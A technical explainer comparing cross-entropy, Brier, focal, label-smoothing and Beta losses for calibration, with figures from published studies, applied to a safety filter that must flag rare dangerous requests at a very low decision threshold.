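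Labels in safety data are imperfect. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of prompts. The researchers chose prompts on which an ensemble of classifiers was unsure, so the mismatch is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another, so part of the mismatch probably reflects real ambiguity.

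The errors are also unlikely to be random. According to *Protect* (2025), many publicly available safety datasets are labelled by keyword, which misses the context. If every harmless question containing the word "bomb" is labelled "dangerous", a model can learn that consistent mistake as easily as a true pattern. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports this effect for a language model trained on labelled tweets, whose true performance stayed high under random label errors, even at high rates, but not under errors made by human annotators.

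For a rare class, checking the labels by hand is simpler than using a robust loss. In the example, only about 1,100 requests are labelled "dangerous", so people can check all of them. That would remove nearly all the harmful errors, since random mistakes would leave a real danger labelled "safe" in only about one in ten such datasets. The operator could then keep cross-entropy and its strong correction of confident mistakes.

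### How label smoothing blurs right and wrong answers

Label smoothing corrects a missed danger almost as strongly as cross-entropy does, but models trained with it are worse at separating their errors from their correct answers. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two losses' gradients.

With K classes, let π_k be the probability the model gives to class k, and let y_k be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The slopes with respect to the logit of class k are

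cross-entropy: π_k − y_k

label smoothing: π_k − (1 − α)y_k − α/K

and subtracting the first from the second leaves α(y_k − 1/K).

The top logit belongs to the class the model predicts. If the prediction is right, y_k is 1 and smoothing adds a downward push of α(1 − 1/K) to this logit. If it is wrong, y_k is 0 and smoothing adds an upward push of α/K. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, these pushes are 0.0999 and 0.0001. Averaged over the possible labels, the extra downward push is α(1 − P_error − 1/K), where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong.

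Suppose a model is equally confident on two images, a familiar one with a P_error of 0.05 and an unfamiliar one with a P_error of 0.6. Smoothing pushes the top logit down by an extra 0.095 on the familiar image but only 0.04 on the unfamiliar one. The model therefore loses more confidence where it is more likely to be right, which is why the ranking suffers when the model fits some inputs worse than others.

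Xia and colleagues checked the prediction on images outside the training set. Among predictions with the same reported confidence, wrong ones had higher top logits than right ones under label smoothing, while under cross-entropy the two were roughly level. In their test on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches, they accepted the 9,088 most confident predictions of each 50-layer network. The number of errors among them rose with the amount of smoothing:

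| Training | Errors accepted | Sketches accepted | Error rate on accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 168 | 1,148 | 1.2% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 470 | 1,666 | 2.3% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 774 | 2,280 | 3.3% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 905 | 2,362 | 3.8% |

More of the unfamiliar sketches were also among the smoothed networks' most confident predictions. A vision transformer, a different kind of network, showed the same pattern more weakly. Its error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6.3% under cross-entropy to 11.9% with smoothing at α = 0.1. In a street scene, a smoothed and an unsmoothed model both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident.

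The same subtraction applies to a safety filter with two classes and one logit. With α = 0.1, smoothing adds 0.05 to the upward push on the logit for every safe request and takes 0.05 from it for every danger. Both changes work against separating the two classes. Direct evidence for two classes is more limited. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing made errors harder to separate from correct predictions on two small tables of customer data and on film reviews. However, they used a very strong α of 0.6, and they caution that the results on the tables vary from run to run.

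The repair they recommend is logit normalisation, which earlier researchers had proposed without fully explaining why it worked. After training, the operator divides the top logit by the overall size of all the logits,

v_max / (Σ |v_k|^r)^(1/r),

and uses the result in place of the reported confidence. The exponent r comes from a search on held-back data. The repair works because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but alters this ratio. Logits of 4 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 6 and 4, yet with r = 2 the normalised scores are 0.89 and 0.83. Xia and colleagues prove that for positive logits the higher set always gets the lower score. Since the wrong answers of a smoothed model tend to have the higher top logits, normalisation moves them down the ranking. It brought the smoothed models close to those trained with cross-entropy,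 and it made little difference to the latter.

The repair does little for a two-class filter. The recommended procedure first subtracts the average logit, which leaves two logits of equal size and opposite sign. Their normalised score is then the same for every input, however confident the model is. Even with more classes, the score only ranks inputs and isn't a probability, so an operator can't compare it with a threshold of 0.001 derived from how bad each kind of error is. For a filter that needs such a threshold, training with cross-entropy from the start is simpler.

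## Which decision thresholds does each loss care about?

Cross-entropy and the Brier loss are both minimised on average by predicting the true risk, but cross-entropy corrects a confidently missed danger hundreds of times more strongly. This is because every proper loss for two classes is a weighted sum of the penalties for wrong decisions at all possible thresholds, and the two losses weight those thresholds differently. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace the weighted-sum result back to 1966 and use it to design losses for a chosen threshold.

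### A loss as a sum over thresholds

For an operator with threshold t, scale the costs so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. The service's costs of 1 and 999 then become 0.001 and 0.999. A dangerous request scored at p gets past every operator whose threshold is above p, and a safe request scored at p sets off the alarm of every operator whose threshold is below p. Adding up these costs, with a weight w(t) for each threshold, gives

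loss on a dangerous request = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt

loss on a safe request = ∫₀ᵖ t w(t) dt.

The slope of the loss with respect to p is −(1 − p)w(p) when y = 1 and p w(p) when y = 0, so for either label it is (p − y)w(p). Averaging over the labels replaces y with η, so the weight w(p) is the factor that multiplied p − η in the earlier formulas for the slope of the average loss. It is 1/(p(1 − p)) for cross-entropy and 2 at every threshold for the Brier loss.

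Focal loss and label smoothing are not proper until the operator corrects their scores with the formulas given earlier. Buja and colleagues also show that w is minus the second derivative of the lowest achievable expected loss, which gives the weights for both corrected losses.

| Loss | Weight at t = 0.001 | Weight at t = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1, corrected | 16.8 | 3.24 | 5 |
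| Cross-entropy | 1,001 | 4 | 250 |
| Focal, γ = 2, corrected | 404 | 0.89 | 450 |

Only the ratio matters, because multiplying a whole loss by a constant doesn't change which model minimises it.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes the Brier loss as spreading its weight evenly over the threshold t, and cross-entropy as spreading it evenly over the log-odds of t. The odds quadruple between thresholds of 0.0005 and 0.002, as they do between 1/3 and 2/3, so cross-entropy gives these two ranges almost exactly the same total weight. The Brier loss gives the lower range about 220 times less weight than the upper one.

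Half of cross-entropy's weight on extreme thresholds doesn't help the service, because it lies near t = 1, where a false alarm would be far worse than a miss. Buja and colleagues warn that trying to do well at both extremes can produce a model that does badly at both.

### Which errors an imperfect model keeps

The threshold weights don't move the minimum of a proper loss, so they matter only when the model can't get every score right. If a request has true risk η and the model reports p, the decision is wrong only for thresholds between p and η. A wrong decision at threshold t has an expected loss |η − t| higher than the right one, and the excess loss is the weighted sum of these differences. The table compares two errors of equal size in opposite directions, showing the excess cross-entropy in nats (natural-log units) and the service's own excess loss in false alarms.

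| Error | Excess cross-entropy | Excess Brier loss | Excess cost at t = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.01 reported as 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.0001 | 9.0 |
| Risk of 0.0001 reported as 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

Understating the risk is ten times as bad for the service as overstating it. Cross-entropy penalises understating it only about four times as much, and the Brier loss penalises both errors equally. The Brier loss also gives a penalty of 0.0001 for reporting 0.49 when the risk is 0.5, an error that would matter to almost nobody. Cross-entropy's penalty for that error is 0.0002, about 1/180 of its penalty for the understated risk.

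The service's 100 dangerous requests might come from two groups of requests: 5,000 with a risk of 0.01, which a small model scores at 0.0001, and 100 with a risk of 0.5, which it scores at 0.4. If the model has the capacity to correct only one group, correcting the large one lowers total cross-entropy by 181, and correcting the small one lowers it by 2. Total Brier loss falls by 0.49 for the large group and 1.0 for the small one, so a model trained on Brier loss does better to correct the small group. But the service already flags everything in that group, so correcting it changes no decisions, while correcting the large group brings a benefit equivalent to avoiding 45,000 false alarms.

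### Choosing the weights

Since any non-negative weights give a proper loss, an operator can choose them to suit the decision. Buja and colleagues propose the family

w(t) = t^(a−1) (1 − t)^(b−1).

Setting a = b = 0 gives cross-entropy, and a = b = 1 gives the Brier loss up to a constant factor. When a and b are positive, the weights follow the shape of a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with mean a/(a + b). Increasing both in proportion narrows the curve. In the limit, only one threshold has any weight, and the loss measures only the errors made at that threshold. Gradient descent can't minimise this loss, because the loss is flat except where a score crosses the threshold. "Tailoring" means choosing a and b to concentrate the weight near the threshold in use while keeping it spread widely enough for training to work.

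Their first demonstration recreates an artificial example by Hand and Vinciotti. It has 4,000 points in a square, and each point's risk depends only on its angle as seen from one corner, rising from 0 along one edge to 1 along the other. The ideal boundary between flagged and unflagged points is a straight line through that corner, with a slope that depends on the threshold. Logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of the two coordinates with cross-entropy, can only produce parallel boundaries, so changing the threshold shifts the line without turning it. Its lines are roughly parallel to the ideal boundary for t = 0.5. With a = 6 and b = 14, which centre the weight on 0.3, the same kind of model came close to the ideal boundary for t = 0.3.

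The gain on real data was smaller. Buja and colleagues predicted diabetes in 724 people using logistic regression and a linear model tailored to a threshold of 0.9, with 200 random splits of the data for each. Compared with logistic regression, the tailored model had significantly lower costs at a threshold of 0.95, a borderline advantage at 0.9 and slightly higher costs at 0.5.

Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, prove that the problem with parallel boundaries can't always be fixed after training. In their example, a linear model could make the best decision on every input, but training it with cross-entropy gives a boundary with the wrong slope, which no threshold can correct. Training with a loss built from the costs gives the right slope. The proof needs a model that can draw the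 best boundary but is too simple to represent the true risk everywhere. They generally found a gap between the two kinds of loss on standard datasets too, particularly with very simple models. Buja and colleagues likewise expected flexible models to gain little from tailoring the loss to the costs.

Tailoring also makes training harder. With the usual sigmoid, a loss in the Beta family is convex in the logit only if a and b both lie between −1 and 0. Cross-entropy meets this condition, but the Brier loss and every loss tailored with positive a and b fail it, so gradient descent on them may stall far from the minimum. Buja and colleagues argue that the fits can still be stable if the model is somewhat underconfident on both sides of the threshold, but they expect trouble when it overfits.

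### Beta losses in deep networks

Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, relate the weights to uncertainty about the costs of errors. Operators rarely know these costs exactly during training, but they may know which cost ratios are plausible. If a probability distribution describes this uncertainty, the expected cost of the model's decisions is a proper loss. Its weight at each threshold is the probability density of the matching cost ratio, multiplied by the average overall size of the costs at that ratio. When that size doesn't depend on the ratio, a Beta distribution over ratios leads to a Beta loss. One can therefore train a network directly on the quantity later used to evaluate it, which ought to be the best choice.

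They tested this on six tasks in which an 18-layer network had to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as deer and planes or shirts and pullovers. They added noise to the images and deleted pixels until accuracy on held-back data fell below 90%, because otherwise most scores would have been close to 0 or 1 and only extreme costs would have changed any decision. They then trained with 63 Beta losses and evaluated the results under 99 cost scenarios, each a different Beta distribution.

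Komisarenko reports that the loss matching a scenario was rarely the best for it and often not competitive. The most reliable loss was Beta(25,25), which was among the ten best in 53% of the comparisons. Beta(20,30) and Beta(18,12), which are also centred fairly close to 0.5, came next at 47%.

Komisarenko and Kull next compared Beta(25,25) with the best of cross-entropy, focal loss and label smoothing in each scenario, after temperature scaling. Beta(25,25) had the lower cost in most cases, especially when the two errors had similar costs. Its advantage shrank or reversed as the costs became more unequal. On a pneumonia chest X-ray dataset, for example, it was 3% worse than the best alternative when one error cost on average nine times as much as the other.

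For standard measures, they used nine datasets, adding three medical ones in which one class was about 3.5 times as common as the other. The table shows each loss's average rank (1 is best) over the nine. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Loss | Cross-entropy on test data | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(25,25) | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
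| Label smoothing | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.72 |
| Focal | 2.56 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| Cross-entropy | 3.39 | 2.94 | 3.28 |

The Nemenyi test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Here, two losses must be more than 1.56 ranks apart to differ significantly. Beta(25,25) was significantly better only than cross-entropy, and only on accuracy and test-set cross-entropy. With nine datasets, the test can detect only large differences, so the other gaps could be real or due to chance.

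The results on medical datasets are another reason for caution about rare dangers. On one set of chest X-rays, training with Beta(25,25) gave the highest accuracy of the four losses, 93.9%, but an AUC of only 0.512, so the model ranked the images barely better than chance. Training with cross-entropy gave an AUC of 0.562. On the pneumonia images, Beta(25,25) again gave the highest accuracy, but the model's cross-entropy on the test data was 0.99, the worst of the four and worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by predicting 0.5 for every image.

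### Why matching the loss to the costs rarely won

The theory predicts part of this result. Accuracy measures decisions at a threshold of 0.5, and the Beta(25,25) loss has about 95% of its weight on thresholds between 0.36 and 0.64. It is therefore nearly tailored to accuracy, the measure on which it did best.

The failure of the matching losses in unequal scenarios needs another explanation, which may lie in the shape of their gradients. A two-class network usually starts training with scores near 0.5. With the weights scaled to total 1, the gradient on a dangerous example at that score has size 0.70 under Beta(25,25) but only 0.000000004 under Beta(5,45), the loss that matches an average cost ratio of nine to one. A loss that is right for the final decision can therefore be almost useless for training a network to make it. Training methods that rescale small gradients would reduce this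 handicap, so it may not fully explain the failure.

Overfitting could also contribute. Large networks tend to be overconfident on new data, and Buja and colleagues expected tailoring to become unstable under that condition. Tailoring also has little benefit when a network is flexible enough to represent the true risk closely.

Other training choices can matter as much as the loss. Komisarenko and Kull (2023) observe in *Rethinking the choice of loss functions for classification with deep learning*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the experiments, that two losses could perform more alike than one loss did at two stages of training. An operator comparing losses therefore has to choose the stopping point for each by the same rule, preferably one based on the relevant misclassification costs.

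### Costs of a thousand to one

Beta(25,25) weighting is poorly suited to a service with a threshold of 0.001, where its weight is more than 10^57 times smaller than at 0.5. For a dangerous request scored at 0.001, the gradient is about 10^−60, too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Temperature scaling can't recover a distinction between risks of 0.0001 and 0.01 that training never rewarded.

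Tailoring the loss to a threshold of 0.001 instead, for example with Beta(1,999), gives the same missed danger a usable push of 0.37. But at a score of 0.5 the push is about 10^−298, so a network that starts there would not learn. An operator could train with cross-entropy first and switch to the tailored loss once the scores are low. But the tailored loss would still not correct safe requests that the model scores at 0.5, so the service would keep flagging them.

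Komisarenko and Kull's image tasks can't show which approach works best at a threshold as low as 0.001. The test set for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes has 2,000 images, half from each class, so one or two images could decide the result.

Barnes and Henn (2023), in *Addressing misclassification costs in machine learning through asymmetric loss functions*, studied costs closer to the service's. Their application was finding defects in manufactured patterns, where passing a faulty item is much worse than rejecting a good one, although they used public image datasets as stand-ins. They trained networks with versions of focal loss that treat the two classes differently. When a miss cost more than 64 times as much as a false alarm, these losses reduced the total cost by 15% to 40% compared with weighted cross-entropy, which multiplies the loss on one class by a constant. This held for thresholds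 between 0.2 and 0.5, but at that cost ratio the right threshold for accurate probabilities is below 0.016. Some of the saving may therefore come from raising the scores of borderline items past a threshold that was too high, and lowering the threshold would do the same without retraining.

A fairer comparison would give each loss a threshold that suits its scores and count misclassification costs only over the range of thresholds the operator considers plausible. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* proposes measures that average the cost over such a range. For the service, the range might run from 0.0005 to 0.002. The test data would need enough dangerous requests with scores in or below that range to show which loss misses fewer of them.

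## Which loss gives better-calibrated networks in experiments?

On the usual image benchmarks, focal loss generally gives better-calibrated networks than cross-entropy. This is unexpected, because focal loss and label smoothing distort probabilities at their minimum, while cross-entropy and the Brier loss do not.

### Focal loss against the other three

Later studies mostly build on a 2020 comparison in which Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on eleven combinations of dataset and architecture. Nine were image tasks with classes of equal size, and two were text tasks, sorting newsgroup posts by topic and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Focal loss used γ = 5 for examples with p_t below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest, while label smoothing used α = 0.05. The table gives the ECE in percent for five combinations, before and after temperature scaling.

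| Task | Cross-entropy | Brier | Label smoothing | Focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 4.35 / 1.35 | 1.82 / 1.08 | 2.96 / 1.67 | 1.55 / 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | 17.52 / 3.42 | 6.52 / 3.64 | 7.81 / 4.01 | 4.50 / 2.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), 50 layers | 15.32 / 5.48 | 4.44 / 4.13 | 15.23 / 6.51 | 1.76 / 1.76 |
| Newsgroup posts | 17.92 / 2.39 | 13.58 / 3.22 | 4.79 / 2.54 | 6.92 / 2.19 |
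| Film reviews (two classes) | 7.37 / 2.62 | 9.01 / 2.79 | 4.84 / 4.11 | 9.19 / 1.83 |

Focal loss had the lowest ECE of the four losses on seven of the eleven combinations before temperature scaling and on all eleven after it, although its lead over the Brier loss was often within the margin of error. Accuracy hardly changed with the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10, the 50-layer networks misclassified 4.95% to 5.29% of test images.

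Mukhoti and colleagues also checked whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less certain about unfamiliar images, using photographs of house numbers. They used the spread of each network's probabilities to tell the two kinds of photograph apart. For a 110-layer network, the AUC was 0.62 under cross-entropy, 0.69 under label smoothing, 0.91 under focal loss and 0.95 under the Brier loss. But with a wider network, cross-entropy reached 0.97 and focal loss 0.98, so the architecture mattered at least as much as the loss. Label smoothing was the worst of the four on the wider network, at 0.85.

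### Why an improper loss can come out ahead

A proper loss guarantees true probabilities only at its minimum, with unlimited data. But the CIFAR networks were trained on the same photographs 350 times, and cross-entropy kept enlarging their logits even on photographs they already classified correctly. The best temperatures for the cross-entropy networks on CIFAR were between 2.1 and 2.8, so their logits were more than twice as large as they should have been.

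Focal loss counteracts this growth. The logits that minimise it are smaller than those that minimise cross-entropy, by a factor of about 3.7 for two classes and γ = 3. Its gradient also shrinks faster as the network becomes confident in the correct class. When that class has probability p_t = 0.9, the gradient with γ = 3 is about 260 times smaller than that of cross-entropy, so the logits grow slowly even if the network has memorised the labels. Mukhoti and colleagues saw this in the last layer's weights, which were larger under focal loss early in training but became smaller than under cross-entropy between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network's calibration was getting worse.

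The film reviews allow a rough check, because the factor of 3.7 applies to two classes. The cross-entropy model had a best temperature of 1.8. If focal loss only divided the logits by 3.7, its best temperature would be 1.8 / 3.7 = 0.49, and with γ fixed at 3 it was 0.5. The close match may be partly luck, since the variable schedule in the table treats most examples the same way but had a best temperature of 0.7. For the 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the same calculation predicts about 0.7, but the best temperature was 1.1. That focal network had become more confident than the minimum of its loss implies, as one would expect if it had memorised its labels.

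Stopping cross-entropy training early is a worse remedy. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the version of the network with the lowest ECE on held-out data, calibration improved but test error rose significantly.

*Geometric Insights into Focal Loss* (Kimura and Naganuma, 2024) offers a different explanation. It argues that focal loss flattens the loss surface, so the loss changes less sharply as the parameters move away from the best fit, and conjectures that this flatness improves calibration. In the paper's approximation, focal loss multiplies the curvature by (1 − p_t)^γ, which is 0.001 for γ = 3 and p_t = 0.9. The same factor appears in the gradient, so it is hard to tell whether flatness or the slower growth of the logits is responsible for the better calibration.

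### When the two errors fail to cancel

Focal loss improves calibration only if the network would otherwise be overconfident by roughly the right amount. Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, repeated the comparison on fifteen combinations with five runs of each. After temperature scaling, focal loss had the lowest ECE of the four losses on eleven of them. The exceptions included all three ImageNet networks. Before temperature scaling, their ECE was 1.3–2.9% under cross-entropy but 16.8–19.2% under focal loss. The cross-entropy networks were not overconfident there, probably because ImageNet is too large to memorise easily, so focal loss had no overconfidence to offset and made its networks underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the focal-loss networks' ECE to 2.2–2.6%, still above the 1.3–1.8% of the cross-entropy networks.

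Focal loss also did worse than cross-entropy on two-class tasks, which are the closest to a safety filter. On the film reviews, focal loss with γ fixed at 3 had an ECE of 16.05% before temperature scaling, more than double that of cross-entropy. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) included a task with positive and negative Amazon reviews, where the average test cross-entropy was 0.302 for the model trained with focal loss and 0.225 for the one trained with cross-entropy. Horowitz and Gal trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, which leaves less room for overfitting.

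Errors that cancel on average may not cancel at every level of confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found that γ = 4 gave the lowest overall ECE for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. With γ = 3, the network was still overconfident in its least confident predictions. In the middle of the confidence range, it was about right with γ = 3 and underconfident with γ = 4.

### Attempts to balance over- and underconfidence

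AdaFocal, the method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, therefore gives each level of confidence its own γ. After every pass through the training data, it sorts held-back examples into 15 groups by confidence and updates each group's value:

new γ = old γ × e^(confidence − accuracy)

AdaFocal gives overconfident groups of predictions a larger γ and underconfident groups a smaller one. If γ falls below 0.2, the method switches to inverse focal loss, −(1 + p_t)^γ log p_t, which increases the gradient on examples the network already gets right. On CIFAR-10, γ settled near 1 for the most confident predictions and near its upper limit of 20 for the least confident. On ImageNet, all but one of the groups switched to the inverse loss. AdaFocal had the lowest ECE on 14 of the 15 combinations before temperature scaling and on 12 after it. Part of its advantage before temperature scaling comes from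 using held-back labels during training, which the other losses do not use.

Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) instead changed the factor in focal loss to (1 − p_t + p_j)^γ, where p_j is the largest probability below p_t. The factor stays large while p_j is close to p_t, so training continues to separate the two classes. This dual focal loss gave the 50-layer networks an ECE of 0.46% on CIFAR-10 and 1.08% on CIFAR-100 without temperature scaling, though with only one random seed. It would still inflate small risks in a two-class filter. If p_j counts as zero when no class ranks below the true one, then with γ = 2 and a true risk of 0.001, the expected loss is lowest at a score of about 0.046, compared with 0.073 for ordinary focal loss.

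Some researchers instead recommend letting the network become overconfident and correcting it afterwards. Tao and colleagues attribute inverse focal loss, as a calibration method, to a separate group led by Wang. That group argued in 2021 that focal loss squeezes easy and hard examples into a narrow range of scores. Temperature scaling can stretch that range but can't recover distinctions that training has erased. On this view, overconfident training preserves the distinctions and leaves more room for later correction.

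Tao and colleagues' results support this argument only weakly. After temperature scaling, inverse focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on six of ten combinations, but a lower ECE than focal loss on only two. However, ECE tests the argument only indirectly, because a network can have a low ECE without distinguishing well between easy and hard examples.

### What remains after temperature scaling

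In an October 2026 comparison, Horowitz and Gal judged training methods mainly by their cross-entropy on test data, which also penalises methods that lose useful distinctions. They tuned every method by cross-entropy on held-back data. On the CIFAR tasks, the gap in ECE between the best and worst of eight training methods was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before temperature scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 points after it. Fitting a single number, the temperature, after training can therefore provide much of the benefit of training methods that lower confidence.

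The table shows test cross-entropy after temperature scaling on six of the paper's tasks (lower is better). The last column is for NeSCal, the paper's own method, which trains with cross-entropy plus a penalty for giving different predictions to inputs that the network represents similarly.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Focal | Label smoothing | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.219 | 0.170 |
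| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.895 | 0.794 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.442 | 1.495 | 1.456 | 1.410 |
| Jannis (tabular data) | 0.712 | 0.758 | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| Covertype (tabular data) | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.259 | 0.245 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.731 | 0.707 | 0.636 | 0.729 |

On the two CIFAR tasks shown, the difference between cross-entropy and focal loss was smaller than the variation between runs, although focal loss was clearly better on CIFAR-100 with a wider network (0.768 against 0.807). Focal loss was clearly worse than cross-entropy on the tabular data, even after temperature scaling. Label smoothing was worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR but much better on the newsgroup posts.

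NeSCal's results suggest that an operator can keep a proper loss and improve the network in other ways. But its penalty could do harm when a danger is rare. Horowitz and Gal prove that if a model is more likely to be right about one of two neighbouring inputs than the other, forcing its predictions for them to agree guarantees some error on at least one. A dangerous request surrounded by similar harmless ones is such a case.

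### Do all four losses lead to the same network?

Zhou and colleagues explain the near-identical accuracies of their large, long-trained networks by a pattern called neural collapse. The last layer of a network computes the logits from a list of numbers called features. Late in training, all examples of a class have nearly the same features, the class averages lie equally far apart, and the last layer assigns each input to the nearest average. They prove that this arrangement is the only optimum for cross-entropy, focal loss and label smoothing, as earlier work had shown for squared error. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with each of the four losses approached this arrangement over 800 passes through the data. Accuracy differed noticeably between the losses in smaller networks and after shorter training.

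The proof requires classes of equal size, more features than classes, and a penalty on large weights and features. It also lets the features of each training example take any value. Two identical requests, one labelled dangerous and one safe, could then have different features, which is impossible in a real network. This assumption excludes all inputs whose true risk is strictly between 0 and 1, which are the inputs where focal loss and cross-entropy have different optimal predictions. For focal loss, the guarantee that gradient descent can find the optimum covers only examples whose correct label gets a probability (p_t) of at least 0.21, so it doesn't apply to a dangerous request that the model gives a 0.001 probability of being dangerous.

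Neural collapse also doesn't determine calibration, because the features learned under different losses match only up to a rotation and a change of scale. Suppose the top logit in a ten-class network is 5 above the other nine, which are equal. The network's confidence is then 0.943. Doubling all the logits raises the confidence to 0.9996 without changing the predicted class or the geometry. Two losses can therefore produce equally accurate networks with very different ECEs, as Mukhoti and colleagues found. The squared error in this theory is also computed on the logits rather than the probabilities, so the result doesn't cover the Brier loss.

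### Label smoothing in language models

Instruction tuning trains a language model on example requests with good replies, normally using cross-entropy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports that instruction tuning makes models overconfident on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and then tests tuning with label smoothing at α = 0.1. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on two translated versions of such questions. The table gives the ECE in percent, without and with smoothing, for models tuned on the Tulu3Mixture dataset.

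| Model | MMLU, English | GlobalMMLU, 42 languages | MMLU-ProX, 29 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34.1 → 2.0 | 18.5 → 4.3 | 10.0 → 5.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 9.6 → 2.8 | 6.6 → 4.6 | 12.9 → 10.7 |
| Llama 3 (English) or 3.1, 8 billion | 5.0 → 1.2 | 7.3 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 14.8 |

Smoothing reduced the ECE in every case and changed accuracy on the English questions by at most half a percentage point. In the multilingual tests, tuning made models more confident even in languages absent from the tuning data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Smoothing only the tuning data's labels was enough to counteract this. On GlobalMMLU, it brought the ECE of all three models close to its level before tuning. The benefit was smaller on MMLU-ProX, which offers up to ten answers per question. There, Mistral's ECE fell from 15.0% to 12.9% after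 ordinary tuning, so instruction tuning doesn't always harm calibration.

Label smoothing sets a minimum target probability for each wrong answer. This minimum causes problems for a two-class filter, but it is tiny here because the smoothing is spread over the whole vocabulary. With α = 0.1 and 128,000 words and word fragments, the target for each wrong one is less than one in a million.

Smoothing helped less in small models. Among Llama 3 models tuned on the same data, the 8-billion-parameter version improved, the 3-billion version improved much less, and the 1-billion version hardly at all. The explanation in the 2025 paper is that small models with large vocabularies can't become very confident in the first place. A model computes its logits from D internal numbers, where D is called the hidden size, and the logits can't grow beyond a limit proportional to √D. If that limit is ρ√D and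 the vocabulary has V entries, the highest probability that the model can give to one entry is about

1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−ρ√D)).

In an invented example with ρ√D = 12 and V = 128,000, the highest possible probability is 0.56. Reducing the vocabulary to 32,000 raises it to 0.84, and doubling the hidden size instead raises it to 0.995. Smoothing only lowers confidence, so it can't help a model that is not overconfident.

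Gemma 2 does not fit this account well. It has a small hidden size and the largest vocabulary of the models tested, yet smoothing helped it most. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to soft-capping, a step in Gemma 2 that limits the size of the logits, and argue that it allows a small model to become overconfident. But by their own formula, smaller logits should make high confidence harder to reach. The dependence on model size is therefore better supported for Llama than as a general rule.

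### The top answer on common classes

Almost all of the ECE figures above cover only a model's top answer, on test data where every class is common. They are a poor guide to the calibration of a safety filter, whose top answer is nearly always "safe".

An error that barely affects the ECE can greatly change which requests such a filter flags. Suppose the effects of focal loss and overfitting almost cancel, leaving all logits 10% too small. A prediction that should have a confidence of 0.80 then has 0.78, which looks well calibrated. But a true risk of 0.001 becomes a reported probability of 0.002, and at a threshold of 0.001 the filter flags every request with a true risk above about 0.0005.

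ECE can also miss the problem completely. Mukhoti and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so the top bin covers all confidences above 0.933, including every request that a filter scores below 0.067. Suppose a filter gives a score of 0.0001 to requests with a true risk of 0.01, and a score of 0.01 to an equal number of requests with a true risk of 0.0001. The two errors cancel within the bin and the ECE is zero, yet at a threshold of 0.001 the filter makes the wrong decision on every request. Computing the ECE separately for each class, as some of these studies also do, doesn't help if the bins have the same width, because all these scores then fall into the lowest bin for the dangerous class.

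## What changes when the dangerous class is rare in the training data?

A safety filter's training data may contain thousands of safe requests for every dangerous one. Developers often respond by giving the dangerous examples more weight, showing them to the model more often, or shifting the logits. All three change the model's predicted probabilities, so an operator who uses a threshold of 0.001 has to know by how much.

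### How common examples outweigh rare ones

Suppose a network starts training on the service's 1,000,000 requests with every score at 0.5. Under cross-entropy, the 100 dangerous requests push the bias up with a total force of 50, while the 999,900 safe requests push it down with a force of 499,950. The scores therefore fall on every request, including the dangerous ones. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for many classes. In a simplified model of the start of training, the push on a class's weights increases linearly with the number of examples in the class, and is negative for any class smaller than average.

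This pressure fades as training continues. Once every score has fallen to the base rate of 0.0001, the two forces are equal, and dangerous requests account for about 90% of the total cross-entropy. The lasting problem is the shortage of dangerous examples. With batches of 256 requests, only about one batch in 40 contains a dangerous request, and the network has just 100 examples from which to learn what dangerous requests have in common.

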